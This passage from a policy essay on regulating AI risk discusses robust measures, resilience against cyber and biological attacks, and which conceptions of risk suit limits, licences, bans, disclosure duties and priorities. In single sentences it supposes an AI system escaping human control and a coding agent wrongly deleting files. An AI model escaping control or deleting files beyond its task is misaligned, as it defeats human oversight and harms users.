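Regulators can also look for robust measures, which work acceptably across many possible futures but needn't be the best in any of them. Safeguards are robust in the release decision because they are the best option for any probability between 1 in 9,500 and 1 in 125, and only slightly worse than the best just outside that range. Someone who estimates 1 in 5,000 and someone who estimates 1 in 200 can therefore support the same rule. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that policies that aren't robust tend to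 fail, either because people can't agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or because they agree on a plan that collapses when the future turns out differently. It finds that most work on governing advanced AI concentrates on preventing harm and neglects what to do when prevention fails.

Resilience is meant to fill that gap. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called it the most neglected defence against AI risks and said it must become central. They see making AI systems do what people intend as only one of many defences. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier defined resilience, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. For cyberattacks, they recommend using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws. For biological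 attacks, they recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, so governments can adopt them without agreeing on how much AI adds to the danger.

They contrast this with restrictions on what AI companies may release. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, they argue, so restrictions provide little extra time, and governments would need increasingly harsh controls to keep the restrictions effective. They require strong justification for any restriction that targets a harm before it occurs, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the usual democratic process.

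Resilience would change the release decision. Suppose faster vaccine production cut the catastrophe's death toll from a million to 200,000. At the top of B's range, release with safeguards would then save an average of 300 lives a year instead of losing 100. Maximin and minimax regret would both favour release with safeguards, so the regulator wouldn't have to choose between the two rules.

Resilience has limits too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments are bad at it, because it takes money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies. Their examples concern criminals and terrorists, and it is less clear what would help a society withstand an AI system that had escaped human control. They see the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage, but someone has to pay for resilience. Expert C could reasonably object if the public has to accept the danger and also pay for the defences.

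### Which conception suits which decision

Regulators make several kinds of decision, and the same conception of risk can pass the five tests for one and fail them for another:

| Decision | Probabilist | Knowledge-based | Contextualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Numerical limit** | Passes for harms common enough to count; fails for catastrophes | Fails alone, but can add a safety margin | Fails, because it has no quantity to limit |
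| **Licence** | Useful evidence, but fails as the only criterion for catastrophes | Passes if the law lists the evidence and someone independent checks it | Passes for fair procedure; fails for safety |
| **Ban** | Passes for well-documented harms; fails for unprecedented ones | Passes only if the law defines the harm, evidence and precaution | Passes if the ban depends on a fact such as missing consent |
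| **Disclosure duty** | Passes if the law fixes the event and the deadline | Passes if the law lists what to disclose | Passes if the law lists what to disclose |
| **Choice of priorities** | Passes for familiar harms; fails for catastrophes | Shows where to do research, but can't rank harms | Finds neglected harms, but can't rank them |

**A numerical limit** must pass all five tests. A law could allow a coding agent to wrongly delete files in at most one task out of 1,000. Different laboratories would get similar results, a court could check them, and the company couldn't influence them much if someone else chose the tasks. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the chance of a catastrophe is just as easy to write down, but it fails the tests of evidence and agreement. According to A, the model in the release decision has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with safeguards, so it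 passes. According to B, the chance is between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 2,000, so nobody can say whether it passes. A law that considered the strength of knowledge could require the whole range to be below the limit. The model would then fail until someone narrowed the range, which would give the company a good reason to fund research.

**A licence** suits the knowledge-based conception better, because the regulator can ask for specific evidence instead of a single probability. It could require independent tests of what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, and an account of who will be able to use the model. A court can check whether the regulator received each item. If the regulator then reduces this evidence to a grade such as "moderate", the criterion fails the third test, because graders may disagree. Contextualists can add procedural conditions, such as an independent assessor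 and a hearing for the people in danger. Courts have long experience of reviewing such conditions, but a company could meet all of them and still release a model that kills a million people.

**A ban** is easiest to justify with probabilities when the harm is well documented, as it was with asbestos. For an unprecedented harm, the regulator needs a precautionary rule like Steel's that specifies the harm, the evidence and the precaution. Some bans need no estimate. For example, the EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent depends partly on whether those people agreed, which a court can establish. A ban on AI that "society considers unacceptable" would fail the first test, because no company could know in advance what it covered.

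**A disclosure duty** is less demanding, because assessors don't have to agree, but disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous release. If A and B both publish, the gap between their estimates is useful information. The main danger is risk hacking, so the law should specify the event and the period. It can also require the company to disclose its data and assumptions, who did the assessment, who paid for it and whom the assessors consulted. An inspector can compare these statements with the company's records.

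**A choice of priorities**, such as how to divide an agency's budget, rarely ends up in court, so the fourth test matters less. Expected deaths are a good guide to familiar hazards, where the agency can compare how many lives the same money would save, but a poor one to the catastrophe in the release decision, which causes an average of 100 deaths a year according to A and anywhere from one to 10,000 according to B. The agency can't tell whether that is larger or smaller than a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year. Under the knowledge-based conception, the agency would spend some of the budget on narrowing B's range, since the result could change which hazard ranks higher. A contextualist would ask who drew up the list of hazards, and might find that it leaves out harms to people who have never had a chance to complain. The agency can add those harms, but it will still need to estimate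 their size before deciding how much to spend on them.
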